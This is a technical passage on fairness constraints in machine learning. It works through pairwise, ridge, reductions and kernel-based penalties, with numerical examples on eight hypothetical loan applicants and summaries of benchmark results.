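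Biased labels are a more serious problem because more data does not fix them. Suppose a biased loan officer had recorded B2, who would have repaid, as a defaulter. Group B would then have only one good payer on record, B1, whom the model accepts. The true positive rate would be 1 in both groups, so the model would satisfy equal opportunity and a penalty on false negatives would have nothing to correct, even though the model would still refuse B2.

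Zafar and colleagues assume in their work on selection rates that biased labels still contain some information about the true ones, since learning from them would otherwise be pointless. Error-rate penalties require the stronger assumption that the labels are rarely wrong, or are wrong about equally often in both groups. Even labels that look objective may not meet it. The COMPAS label records only offences that came to the authorities' attention, so if the police watch one group more closely, that group will appear to reoffend more often.

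## Pairwise and ridge penalties for linear models

The covariance constraint and the mean-score penalties compare group averages, so one person's high score can offset another's low one. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) instead compares pairs of people, one from each group. It penalises the model for giving the two people different scores, and weights each pair by how similar their outcomes were. Because the penalty uses scores rather than decisions, it also works for linear regression, which predicts a number such as a crime rate.

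### Three ways to add up the pairs

The individual penalty squares the difference in each pair and then averages:

$$f_{\text{ind}}(w) = \frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B} d(y_i, y_j)\,(z_i - z_j)^2$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes and $d$ is the weight of the pair. For yes-or-no labels, $d$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. For numerical outcomes, Berk and colleagues use $d = e^{-(y_i - y_j)^2}$, which fades as the outcomes move apart. The group penalty averages first and then squares:

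$$f_{\text{group}}(w) = \left(\frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B} d(y_i, y_j)\,(z_i - z_j)\right)^2$$

The eight applicants form 16 cross-group pairs, of which eight share a label. Among the good payers, A's score minus B's is 1, 3, 0 and 2. Among the defaulters it is 2, 3, 0 and 1. The squared differences add up to 28, so the individual penalty is 28/16 = 1.75. The differences add up to 12, so the group penalty is (12/16)² = 0.5625. Both formulas divide by all 16 pairs, including the eight with different labels, which have a weight of zero.

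None of these differences is negative, so none cancel, and the group penalty is smaller than the individual penalty only because it averages before squaring. If the scores of B1 and B2 rise by 3, to 4 and 2, the differences among good payers become −2, 0, −3 and −1, and the total and the group penalty both fall to zero. The squares still add up to 28, so the individual penalty stays at 1.75. The new model favours group B's good payers and group A's defaulters, and these differences cancel in the group penalty. A3 still gets a loan, so the false positive gap is still 0.5.

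The hybrid penalty prevents this by averaging within each label before squaring. For the eight applicants it is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 before and after the change to B1 and B2. It equals the sum of the two squared penalties that Bechavod and Ligett apply to false positives and false negatives. The hybrid penalty is larger than the other two partly because it divides only by pairs that share a label. A user therefore can't infer the right weight for one penalty from the weight that suits another.

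All three penalties are convex for both linear and logistic regression. The score difference $z_i - z_j = w^\top(x_i - x_j)$ is linear in the weights, a sum of linear functions is linear, and the square of a linear function is convex. The pair weights depend only on the labels, so they stay fixed during training. The same argument applies to a group-aware version with separate weights for each group.

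### What the individual penalty asks for

The individual penalty can be positive even when both groups have identical scores. If the good payers in each group had scores of 2 and 1, two of the four cross-group pairs would still differ by 1. For people who share a label, the average squared difference over cross-group pairs equals the squared gap in group means plus the two within-group variances. For the good payers among the eight applicants, this is 2.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.5.

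The variance terms discourage the model from giving different scores to people who happened to have the same outcome. For example, two borrowers may both repay even though one was a much greater risk, and a lender has good reason to score them differently.

Do, Putzel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty*, give a reason to keep the variance. They prove that the average squared difference in scores limits the gap in mean predictions between groups among people with the same label. In logistic regression, the gap is at most a quarter of the square root of that average. For the good payers among the eight applicants, the limit is 0.47 and the actual gap in mean probability is 0.31. The guarantee covers only probabilities, so the decisions can still differ by more.

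Do and colleagues present the variance term as an addition to the penalties of Bechavod and Ligett and of Berk and colleagues, but it is new only to the group and hybrid forms, since the individual penalty already contains it. With two groups and binary labels, the individual penalty and Do and colleagues' penalty differ only in how much weight each label gets. The new paper mainly contributes the proof and the extension to other outcomes, such as counts and multiple classes.

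Steinberg and colleagues tested the pairwise penalties against two criteria: statistical independence between score and group, and separation, the counterpart of equalised odds. On the crime data, neither penalty could fully satisfy either criterion. As the weight on the group penalty increased, the model first moved closer to separation and then away from it.

### The price of fairness

Berk and colleagues wanted to compare the cost of fairness across datasets whose penalties have different scales. They first train a model $w^*$ without a fairness penalty and record its disparity $f(w^*)$. They then ask how much the error must grow if the model may keep only a fraction $\alpha$ of that disparity:

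$$\text{PoF}(\alpha) = \frac{\min_w \ell(w)\ \text{ subject to }\ f(w) \le \alpha f(w^*)}{\ell(w^*)}$$

The loss $\ell$ in this ratio is the mean squared error, which for logistic regression compares the predicted probabilities with the 0-or-1 labels. A ratio of 1 means that fairness adds no error, and a ratio of 1.2 means that it adds 20%.

Berk and colleagues ran experiments on six datasets, with a single group-blind model and with separate models for each group. They published the price of fairness as curves, so the table describes the curves' shape.

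| Dataset | Size | Smaller group | Sensitive attribute | Price as the permitted disparity shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3,373 | 1,455 | race | rises only mildly |
| Sentencing | 5,969 | 385 | sex | rises only mildly, and alike for all penalties |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 227 | race | rises steadily, and alike for all penalties |
| Law School | 27,478 | 12,079 | sex | rises steadily; for the group penalty, clearly higher with a single model |
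| Default | 30,000 | 11,888 | sex | rises substantially for group and hybrid penalties, much less for the individual one |
| Adult | 32,561 | 10,771 | sex | for the individual penalty, much lower with a single model |

The price of fairness has an upper limit that varies by dataset. A model that gives everyone the same score has no disparity under any of the three penalties, so the price cannot exceed that model's error divided by the unconstrained model's. For the eight applicants, these errors are 0.25 and 0.173, so the limit is 1.44. If the features predict the outcome poorly, the unconstrained model is barely better than a constant, and the price stays low because there is little accuracy to lose. This may partly explain the mild curve on COMPAS, where reoffending is hard to predict.

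For any model, the group penalty is never larger than the individual one, so meeting the same absolute limit on it should reduce accuracy less. In the experiments, it sometimes reduced accuracy more. Berk and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because models with the group penalty needed stronger L2 regularisation, as did separate models for each group. They found that separate models barely improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness on most datasets, and concluded that the debate over using sensitive attributes may matter less than expected, at least for linear models.

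In these experiments, Berk and colleagues randomly sampled at most 21,542 of the roughly 235 million cross-group pairs in Adult, partly because their solver became unstable with more. For yes-or-no labels the sampling was unnecessary, because the penalties depend only on the mean and covariance of the features for each combination of group and label, which can be computed in one pass through the data.

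Their most general finding, that the trade-off depends on the dataset, recurs in recent work on credit scoring. *findr* (2026) compares penalised logistic regression with a neural network and with a semi-structured model that lies between the two. On the Thomas dataset, all three reduced the fairness gap with little visible loss of fit. On the Taiwan data, all three could bring the gap close to zero only with a large loss of fit. The more flexible models had a better trade-off than logistic regression on some datasets but not all.

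### Bounding the variance that the group explains

Pairwise penalties require dividing the data into groups, which is awkward when a sensitive attribute has many values, as age does, or when there are several sensitive attributes. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, handle both cases by limiting how much of the variation in a model's predictions the sensitive attributes can explain.

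The first step splits every feature into a part that the sensitive attributes predict and a remainder $u$. A linear regression of the feature on $s$ does this. If $s$ has two values, the regression simply subtracts the average of the person's own group, so the remainder for schooling is how many more or fewer years a person has than others in the group. The model then predicts

$$z = s^\top\alpha + u^\top\beta$$

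Since $s$ and $u$ are uncorrelated, the variance of the predictions is the sum of two parts, and the constraint limits the share of the first:

$$R^2_s = \frac{\alpha^\top V_s\,\alpha}{\alpha^\top V_s\,\alpha + \beta^\top V_u\,\beta} \le r$$

$V_s$ and $V_u$ are the covariance matrices of $s$ and $u$. Setting $r = 0$ removes all correlation with the sensitive attributes, and setting $r = 1$ has no effect.

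Suppose the eight applicants' scores were a linear regression's predictions of the lender's profit on each loan, relative to the average. The scores have a variance of 1.75. The group means of 0.75 and −0.75 account for 0.5625 of it, or 32%. (These two numbers match the pairwise penalties by coincidence.) Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the covariance but not this share, so a model can't meet the limit by shrinking its weights.

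The drawback is that the constraint is not convex. With one sensitive attribute and one other feature, both with variance 1, and $r = 0.2$, the constraint requires $|\alpha| \le 0.5|\beta|$. The points $(\alpha, \beta) = (0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, -1)$ both satisfy it, but their midpoint $(0.5, 0)$ does not.

Komiyama and colleagues still find the exact optimum. They introduce an auxiliary variable $\gamma$, require the loss to be at most $\gamma$, and minimise $\gamma$. Adding $1/r$ times the fairness constraint to the loss constraint cancels the term that made the problem non-convex. Replacing the fairness constraint with this convex sum enlarges the permitted region only to its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Because the objective is linear, its minimum over the hull is the same as over the original region.

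In tests on four datasets, prediction error rose steadily as the limit tightened. Kernel versions clearly reduced the error for COMPAS and for law students' grades, but not for crime rates or incomes.

### A ridge penalty on the sensitive coefficients

Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, keep the split and the limit $r$ but replace the optimisation. A ridge penalty is another name for an L2 penalty, and they apply it only to the coefficients of the sensitive attributes:

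$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \lVert y - S\alpha - U\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$$

The rows of $S$ and $U$ hold each person's $s$ and $u$. Because the two are uncorrelated, the problem separates into two formulas:

$$\hat\beta = (U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top y, \qquad \hat\alpha = (S^\top S + \lambda I)^{-1}S^\top y$$

The estimate $\hat\beta$ doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so it is computed only once. If the unpenalised model already meets the limit, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, the variance that $s$ explains falls as $\lambda$ grows, so exactly one value of $\lambda$ brings it down to the limit, and a one-dimensional search finds that value.

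If the sensitive attributes are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, there is even a formula for $\lambda$:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert S^\top y\rVert}{c\sqrt{r/(1-r)}} - n, \qquad c^2 = \hat\beta^\top V_u\,\hat\beta$$

Scutari and colleagues print the norm as squared, which contradicts the preceding line of their derivation. For the eight applicants, with group A coded as 1 and group B as −1, $\lVert S^\top y\rVert$ is 6 and $c^2$ is 1.75 − 0.5625 = 1.1875. For a limit of $r = 0.05$, the formula with the unsquared norm gives $\lambda = 6/0.25 - 8 = 16$, which lowers $\hat\alpha$ from 0.75 to 0.25, whereas the printed version would give $\lambda = 136$.

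The exact optimum by Komiyama and colleagues instead sets $\alpha$ to 0.275 and raises all the other coefficients by 10%, because larger coefficients on $u$ also reduce the share that $s$ explains. This adds 0.2375 to the mean squared error, compared with 0.25 for the ridge method. The ridge method is slightly less accurate on the training data, but its coefficients on the other features stay the same however tight the limit is.

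With a single two-valued attribute, the ridge penalty only shifts each group's scores by a constant. At $r = 0.05$ it lowers group A's scores and raises group B's by 0.5, which changes no decision in the example. Even at $r = 0$, where the shift is 0.75, A2 and A3 still have positive scores and B2 and B3 still have negative scores, so the selection rates remain 3/4 and 1/4. Scutari and colleagues describe $r = 0$ as making predictions independent of the sensitive attributes, but, like the covariance constraint, it guarantees only zero correlation with them.

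Matching the whole distribution of predictions closes this loophole. In *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit a model to each group, then give the same prediction to people at the same rank within their groups. With the log loss, the best common prediction is the average of the two groups' probabilities at that rank, weighted by group size. For the eight applicants, both groups get 0.806, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.194, so their selection rates are equal at every threshold.

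The ridge method extends to logistic regression by replacing the squared error with the deviance, which is twice the log loss. The limit then applies to the share of the model's improvement in deviance that comes from the sensitive attributes. Here the other coefficients do change with $r$, though in the original example they changed steadily in one direction.

Both Komiyama's method and the ridge method are group-aware. Even at $r = 0$, computing $u$ requires a new applicant's group. Scutari and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance constraint has the advantage of not needing the group for prediction. This difference can also explain part of any gap in accuracy.

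### How the methods compare

Scutari and colleagues compared the three methods for linear regression on five datasets, with 50 runs of ten-fold cross-validation. At every limit above zero, the ridge method had a lower test error than Komiyama's, though the difference was negligible on crime rates and German credit. It also had a lower error than the linear version of the covariance constraint on incomes, COMPAS and law students' grades.

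Komiyama's method had higher training error than the ridge method on three datasets, and on COMPAS at looser fairness limits. An exact solver for Komiyama's constraint could not do worse, because the ridge solution always satisfies that constraint. Scutari and colleagues explain that the theory behind the exact solution requires sensitive attributes that are not nearly redundant, and that these datasets come close to violating this requirement. The comparison therefore shows that the ridge method is numerically more robust, which matters in practice, but not that its optimum is better.

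Scutari and colleagues also found a flaw in the 2018 experiments. Komiyama and colleagues had computed $u$ with a regularised regression, which leaves $u$ partly correlated with $s$. In a simulation by Scutari and colleagues, this distorted the explained share by 3% to 5% at strict limits and by up to 16% at $r = 0.10$.

The logistic regression models were compared by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). The ridge method scored higher than the covariance constraint on Adult and COMPAS at limits of 0.05 or less, and the two were equal above 0.1. On Bank, they were equal at every limit above zero. Bank has only one sensitive attribute, whereas the methods had to control several together on Adult and COMPAS.

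At $r = 0$, the covariance constraint led to what Scutari and colleagues call a "catastrophic loss" of accuracy, probably because of the implementation. They argue that the constraint must drop every feature correlated with a sensitive attribute, but features can offset one another, so each sensitive attribute rules out only one direction in the space of weights. With 101 features and two sensitive attributes, as in the crime data, 99 directions remain. The linear model that Lohaus and colleagues trained with zero covariance on the Dutch census was also far more accurate than a constant prediction.

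A smaller experiment compared the ridge method with the reductions method. The reductions method had an F1 score of 0.679 on COMPAS and 0.581 on Adult, while the ridge method scored at least 0.689 and 0.614 at every limit. However, Scutari and colleagues ran the reductions method at a single tolerance with default settings. They also defined fairness by explained variance or deviance in all their comparisons, so the results provide little evidence about selection rates.

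### The fairml package

Scutari (2023) describes *fairml*, an R package that contains all three methods. The functions `frrm` and `fgrrm` fit the ridge models, `nclm` fits Komiyama's model, and `zlm` and `zlrm` fit the linear and logistic versions of the covariance constraint. Because the ridge method separates the penalty from the fairness measure, users can replace the explained share with a version for equality of opportunity, Berk's individual penalty or their own function.

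In one example, Scutari predicts the 1990 incomes of 4,908 Americans, with sex, age and race as the sensitive attributes. Without a limit, these attributes explain about 45% of the variance in the predictions. With a limit of 0.05, the model explains 23% of the variance in incomes, compared with nearly twice that without the limit.

Scutari then fits all three methods with the limit at 0.05, after removing the highest incomes, and concludes that the ridge model fits best. However, the limits are not equivalent, because `zlm` limits the correlation with each sensitive attribute, and a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to an explained share of only 0.0025. The covariance model therefore faced a much stricter limit on each attribute, which helps explain why it accounted for 19% of the variance in incomes, compared with 25% for Komiyama's model. The original covariance limit is available only through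 `zlm.orig` and `zlrm.orig`, so a benchmark that calls `zlrm` does not use the 2017 constraint.

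## Reweighting logistic regression: the reductions method

The methods described so far change the loss function or add a constraint that needs a special solver. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) instead train an ordinary classifier many times, with different weights on the examples each time, until its decisions meet a limit on disparity. Benchmark studies often compare this method with the penalised models.

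### Parity as linear constraints

Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the groups' selection rates and $q$ the rate for everyone. With a tolerance of $\epsilon$, demographic parity becomes

$$|q_A - q| \le \epsilon, \qquad |q_B - q| \le \epsilon$$

Each absolute value stands for two inequalities, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low, so two groups give four constraints. Each constraint compares a group's rate with the overall rate, not with the other group's. For the eight applicants, both deviations are 0.25 while the demographic parity gap is 0.5. According to *Reductions*, the user guide to the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, the gap can be up to twice the tolerance.

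Equalised odds applies the same constraints among people who share a label. The method can handle any criterion that is linear in averages over fixed sets of people. It cannot handle predictive parity, which requires accepted people in every group to be equally likely to deserve acceptance, because the model determines who is accepted.

Selection rates are step functions of the weights and so are hard to optimise directly, which is why other methods use surrogates. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a randomised classifier $Q$, which makes each decision with a randomly chosen model. The error and selection rates of $Q$ are weighted averages of its models' rates, so they are linear in the probabilities of choosing each model. Finding the most accurate $Q$ that satisfies the fairness constraint is therefore a convex problem.

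### From multipliers to example weights

The Lagrangian adds each constraint's violation to the error, multiplied by a number $\lambda_k \ge 0$:

$$L(Q, \lambda) = \mathrm{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,(\gamma_k(Q) - \epsilon)$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the deviation that constraint $k$ limits. Let $\lambda_A$ be the multiplier on "A's rate is too high" minus the multiplier on "A's rate is too low", and define $\lambda_B$ the same way for B.

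For fixed multipliers, minimising $L$ is a classification problem in which each decision has a cost. Rejecting person $i$ costs $C_i^0$ and accepting them costs $C_i^1$:

$$C_i^0 = y_i, \qquad C_i^1 = 1 - y_i + \delta_{s_i}, \qquad \delta_a = \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - (\lambda_A + \lambda_B)$$

where $p_a$ is group $a$'s share of the data. Without $\delta$, every mistake costs 1 and every correct decision costs nothing. The fairness constraints add the same amount to the cost of accepting anyone in a group, whatever their label. (For equalised odds, the amount also depends on the label.)

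These costs define a weighted training set. Each person's new label is the lower-cost decision, and their weight is the absolute difference between the two costs, $|C_i^0 - C_i^1|$. Any learner that accepts example weights can train on this set, including standard implementations of logistic regression.

### One round on the eight applicants

Suppose the multipliers are $\lambda_A = 0.25$ and $\lambda_B = -0.25$. Each group makes up half the data, so $\delta_A = 0.25/0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ and $\delta_B = -0.5$.

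| Applicants | Label | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | New label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 → 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A3, A4 | 0 | 0 | 1 → 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B1, B2 | 1 | 1 | 0 → −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B3, B4 | 0 | 0 | 1 → 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Group A's defaulters and group B's good payers now count three times as much as the other applicants. No labels change, because $\delta$ is smaller than 1. If $\delta$ were larger than 1, the labels of A1 and A2 would change to reject and those of B3 and B4 to accept.

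Suppose the model receives the group as a feature, and retraining only shifts each group's scores by a constant. The weighted log loss is then lowest when group A's scores fall by 1.77 and group B's rise by 1.77. In group A only A1 still gets a loan, while B1, B2 and B3 all get one. The model now wrongly rejects A2 and wrongly accepts B3, so accuracy is still 75%, but the gap has gone from 0.5 to −0.5. Leaving out the tolerance, the Lagrangian has fallen from 0.375 to 0.125.

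Neither model is fair on its own, but randomly choosing between them with equal probability gives a fair classifier. It always accepts A1 and B1, never accepts A4 or B4, and accepts each of the other four with probability 1/2. Both groups have an expected selection rate of 1/2, and the expected accuracy is still 75%.

### Exponentiated gradient

Agarwal and colleagues treat the search for the right multipliers as a game. One player chooses models to make the Lagrangian small, and the other chooses multipliers to make it large. The second player keeps a running total $\theta_k$ for each constraint and sets

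$$\lambda_k = \Lambda\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1 + \sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

where $\Lambda$ caps the sum of the multipliers. All totals start at zero, so the multipliers for "too high" and "too low" cancel and the first round is ordinary training. In each round, the learner trains a model $h$ on the reweighted data, which is its best response to the current multipliers. The algorithm then adds $\alpha(\gamma_k(h) - \epsilon)$ to each total, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Multipliers on violated constraints therefore grow exponentially relative to the others. The final classifier is a lottery that gives each round's model an equal chance.

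In the eight-applicant example, the tolerance is 0, the learning rate is 2 and the cap is 1.32. The first model favours group A, so the totals become 0.5 for "A too high" and "B too low" and −0.5 for the other two constraints. The multipliers are then 0.395 for the first two constraints and 0.145 for the other two, and their difference is the 0.25 used above. The second round produces the reversed model, which brings every total back to zero.

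The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a chosen accuracy $\nu$. It computes how far a new model could lower the Lagrangian at the average of the multipliers so far, and how far the Lagrangian would rise if the whole cap went to the most violated constraint. After two rounds in the example, the lottery violates no constraint, so changing the multipliers gains nothing. The average $\lambda_A$ is 0.125, and at that value the reversed model has a Lagrangian of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for the lottery. This difference of 0.0625 would shrink with a lower learning rate.

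Agarwal and colleagues prove that the final lottery's training error is at most $2\nu$ above that of the best fair lottery, and that its unfairness exceeds the tolerance by at most $(1 + 2\nu)/\Lambda$. Keeping this second bound near 0.01 requires a cap $\Lambda$ of about 100. With $\nu = 0.01$, their worst-case bound on the number of rounds is then about 2.6 billion. Practical implementations stop far earlier. Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default. After each round, it also solves for the best lottery over the models found so far, which speeds up convergence.

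On new data, the guarantee weakens for small groups, as it does for the method by Donini and colleagues.

### From a lottery to a single model

A randomised classifier can give different decisions to two people with identical features. In Fairlearn, the same applicant can also get a different decision when the prediction is rerun, unless the user fixes the random seed.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer grid search as an alternative. For demographic parity with two groups, the cost adjustments satisfy $p_A\delta_A + p_B\delta_B = 0$, so it is enough to try a range of values for $\delta_A$, train a model for each and pick the best compromise. Equalised odds requires a two-dimensional grid. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which means too many models to train.

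Grid search can miss fair models. In the example, the reversed model has the lowest cost for every $\delta_A$ between 0 and 1, so the gap jumps from 0.5 to −0.5. A model that accepts only A1 and B1 would have a gap of zero and the same accuracy, but it has the lowest cost only at $\delta_A = 0$, where it ties with three others. The jumps are usually smaller in large datasets.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes a shortcut for a related algorithm, which is to fix the multipliers at their average and train once more. For the eight applicants, this would again give the reversed model.

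Another option, from *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022), is to draw one random threshold and accept everyone whose probability of acceptance in the lottery exceeds it. People with similar probabilities then usually get the same decision. In the example, a threshold below 1/2 accepts A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and a higher threshold accepts only A1 and B1. The gap is zero in both cases, but in general this procedure equalises selection rates only on average over the possible thresholds.

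### The original experiments

Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees as base learners on four datasets, with 75% of each for training.

| Dataset | People | Task | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | sex, or sex and race combined |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | reoffending | race |
| Law school | 20,649 | passing the bar exam | race |
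| Dutch census | 60,420 | prestigious occupation | sex |

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" compares randomised classifiers, trained at fairness tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, with an unconstrained model and three other fairness methods. Reweighting adjusts the weights of the training examples so that group and label are independent. Relabelling flips the labels of training examples near the decision boundary. The third method is the postprocessing algorithm by Hardt and colleagues.

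The results are curves of test error against the largest deviation from the overall rate. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census, where error rose most in relative terms. The reductions method matched or outperformed the others, up to statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often produced models that were not Pareto optimal, and reweighting often left substantial disparity. Postprocessing brought disparity close to zero but sometimes had higher error than the reductions method at a similar disparity. Grid search did not always reach the lowest disparity on the training data, but it closely matched exponentiated gradient on the test data.

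The experiments did not include the prejudice remover or the covariance constraint, so they do not show whether the reductions method improves on a penalty. All the models received the sensitive attribute as a feature, to put them on an equal footing with postprocessing. The method can produce group-blind models, but these results do not show how accurate those models would be.

Exponentiated gradient has done better than grid search in later tests. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic records generated with privacy protection and found that exponentiated gradient reduced disparity modestly, while grid search had almost no effect.

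### Differences from a fairness penalty

The reductions method constrains decisions, so in the earlier counterexample with zero covariance, it would detect the unequal selection rates and raise the multipliers.

The method still uses a surrogate, because logistic regression minimises the weighted log loss, while the guarantees assume that the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error. If $\lambda_A$ in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.25, logistic regression would shift group A's scores down by slightly more than 2, rejecting all of group A and accepting all of group B. This model would have a Lagrangian of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the model that accepts A1, B1, B2 and B3. The algorithm would still detect the disparity, but its models would no longer be best responses, so the proof of near-optimal accuracy would not apply.

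The method also takes a lot of compute. As published, it trains two models per round, one to add to the randomised classifier and one to check whether to stop. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that exponentiated gradient with boosted trees took about ten times as long to fit as the trees alone. Exponentiated gradient was among the best training-time methods they tested, but group-specific thresholds did at least as well.

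The reductions method relies on retraining, so it does not suit tabular foundation models, which make predictions for a new dataset without training on it. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) instead build fairness into pretraining.

The original algorithm handles only yes-or-no decisions. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends it to several classes by constraining the rate at which each group receives each class. The extended version can also enforce demographic parity and equalised odds together. The paper reports fairness improvements of up to 92% in tests on seven multi-class and three binary datasets.

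### The meta-algorithm of Celis and colleagues

*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) also uses multipliers, but its method can handle predictive parity. One version of predictive parity compares false discovery rates, the share of accepted people whose label is 0. The denominator of this rate depends on the model, but if the limit is a fixed number $u$, multiplying both sides by the denominator gives a linear constraint: the number of wrongly accepted people must be at most $u$ times the number accepted.

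A rule that compares groups, such as the p%-rule, sets no fixed limit for any one group. Celis and colleagues therefore solve a series of problems, each applying a different permitted range to all groups, and keep the most accurate solution. A target ratio of 0.8 and a precision of 0.01 require 80 problems.

They do not retrain a classifier for each set of multipliers. They first estimate the joint distribution of features, group and label, then calculate the best multipliers by convex optimisation. For demographic parity, the resulting rule accepts a person if

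$$P(y = 1 \mid x) - 0.5 + \sum_a \lambda_a\,\frac{P(s = a \mid x)}{P(s = a)} > 0$$

Here a positive $\lambda_a$ favours group $a$, the opposite of the sign convention above. Suppose the groups are equally large, $\lambda_A = -0.05$ and $\lambda_B = 0.05$, and an applicant has a 90% chance of belonging to group B given their features. The sum is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, so the applicant needs a repayment probability above 0.42 instead of 0.5. The rule is group-blind because it estimates group membership from the other features instead of taking the group as an input.

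Celis and colleagues tested the method on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, using a Gaussian naive Bayes model of the distribution. Each ratio below is the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 means parity.

| Method | Accuracy | Selection rate ratio | False discovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Constraint on selection rates | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
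| Constraint on false discovery | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Both constraints | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Covariance constraint | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The false discovery constraint changed little because the unconstrained model almost satisfied it already. Imposing both constraints lowered accuracy to 44%, far below that of a constant prediction. On COMPAS, the false discovery ratio reached only about 0.80, compared with 0.98 for group-specific thresholds. Celis and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian model fitting the data poorly. They did not run the reductions method, which learns from the data without modelling its distribution.

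## Kernel, gap and projection penalties trained by gradient descent

The reductions method retrains the model in every round, which takes a lot of compute for a large neural network. A penalty with a usable gradient needs only one training run for each penalty weight. Software such as PyTorch computes the gradient of the penalty along with that of the log loss, and gradient descent uses the combined gradient to update the model one batch of records at a time. The penalty depends only on the model's output, so it works for neural networks as well as logistic regression.

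### The gap penalty

The simplest penalty of this kind is the absolute difference between the groups' mean predicted probabilities:

$$R_{\text{gap}} = |\bar p_A - \bar p_B|$$

For the eight applicants, the gap between the two groups' mean probabilities is 0.306. A version for equal opportunity includes only people with a positive label. Their mean probabilities are 0.806 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so the gap happens to be 0.306 again.

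The gap penalty pushes every probability in a group with the same force, which stays constant until the group means are equal, whereas the prejudice remover's push weakens as the means converge. With two groups, both penalties are zero exactly when the mean probabilities are equal, so both can be zero even when the selection rates differ. In the earlier example, both groups have a mean probability of 0.5, so the gap penalty is zero although the selection rates are 3/4 and 1/4.

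The penalty also falls if the model makes everyone's probability smaller, and only the log loss counteracts this. Dividing all eight probabilities by ten cuts the penalty to 0.031, although members of A are still almost twice as likely to get a loan if a lottery grants loans with these probabilities.

### The kernel penalty

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) compares whole distributions instead of means. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) describes how to use it as a fairness penalty and adds a normalised version that depends less on the settings.

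The method starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. For a batch of $n$ people, one table $K_z$ holds the similarity of every pair's model outputs, and another table $K_s$ holds the similarity of their groups. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, give the usual estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(K_z H K_s H), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

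Multiplying by $H$ subtracts row or column averages. The trace then adds up the products of matching entries, so the result is large when people with similar outputs tend to belong to the same group.

The simplest kernel, the linear one, multiplies the two values. The trace then reduces to the square of $\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)z_i$, and HSIC becomes the squared covariance between group and score, so it misses any dependence that the covariance constraint misses. For the eight applicants, HSIC is 0.375² = 0.14. Dividing by $(n-1)^2$ instead of $n^2$ gives 0.18, a difference that disappears in large batches. Coding the two groups as two separate columns doubles the value.

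The Gaussian kernel, $e^{-(z-z')^2/2\sigma^2}$, gives a high value only to pairs of scores that are close together, so one score of 3 can no longer offset three scores of −1. With this kernel, HSIC is zero only if output and group are independent. With $\sigma = 1$ and division by $n^2$, HSIC is 0.062 for the earlier counterexample with zero covariance and 0.024 for the original applicants.

Independence is a stronger condition than a lender with a single threshold needs. In the earlier example, where selection rates are equal but the covariance is 0.25, HSIC is 0.027, slightly higher than for the original applicants.

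HSIC values are small, which affects the choice of penalty weight. Benchmarks usually apply HSIC to probabilities, and for the eight applicants the squared covariance between probability and group is 0.0059, about a fiftieth of the gap penalty. Han and colleagues, whose benchmark ranks HSIC first overall, tried weights from 50 to 1,000 for HSIC and from 0.2 to 4 for the gap penalty. Searching the same weights for both would miss the useful range for one of them.

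### Newer variants of the kernel penalty

With two groups, a Gaussian HSIC depends on three averages: the mean similarity within group A, within group B and between the groups. Writing them as $m_{AA}$, $m_{BB}$ and $m_{AB}$, HSIC is proportional to $m_{AA} + m_{BB} - 2m_{AB}$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, combine the same averages differently:

$$D_{CS} = \ln m_{AA} + \ln m_{BB} - 2\ln m_{AB}$$

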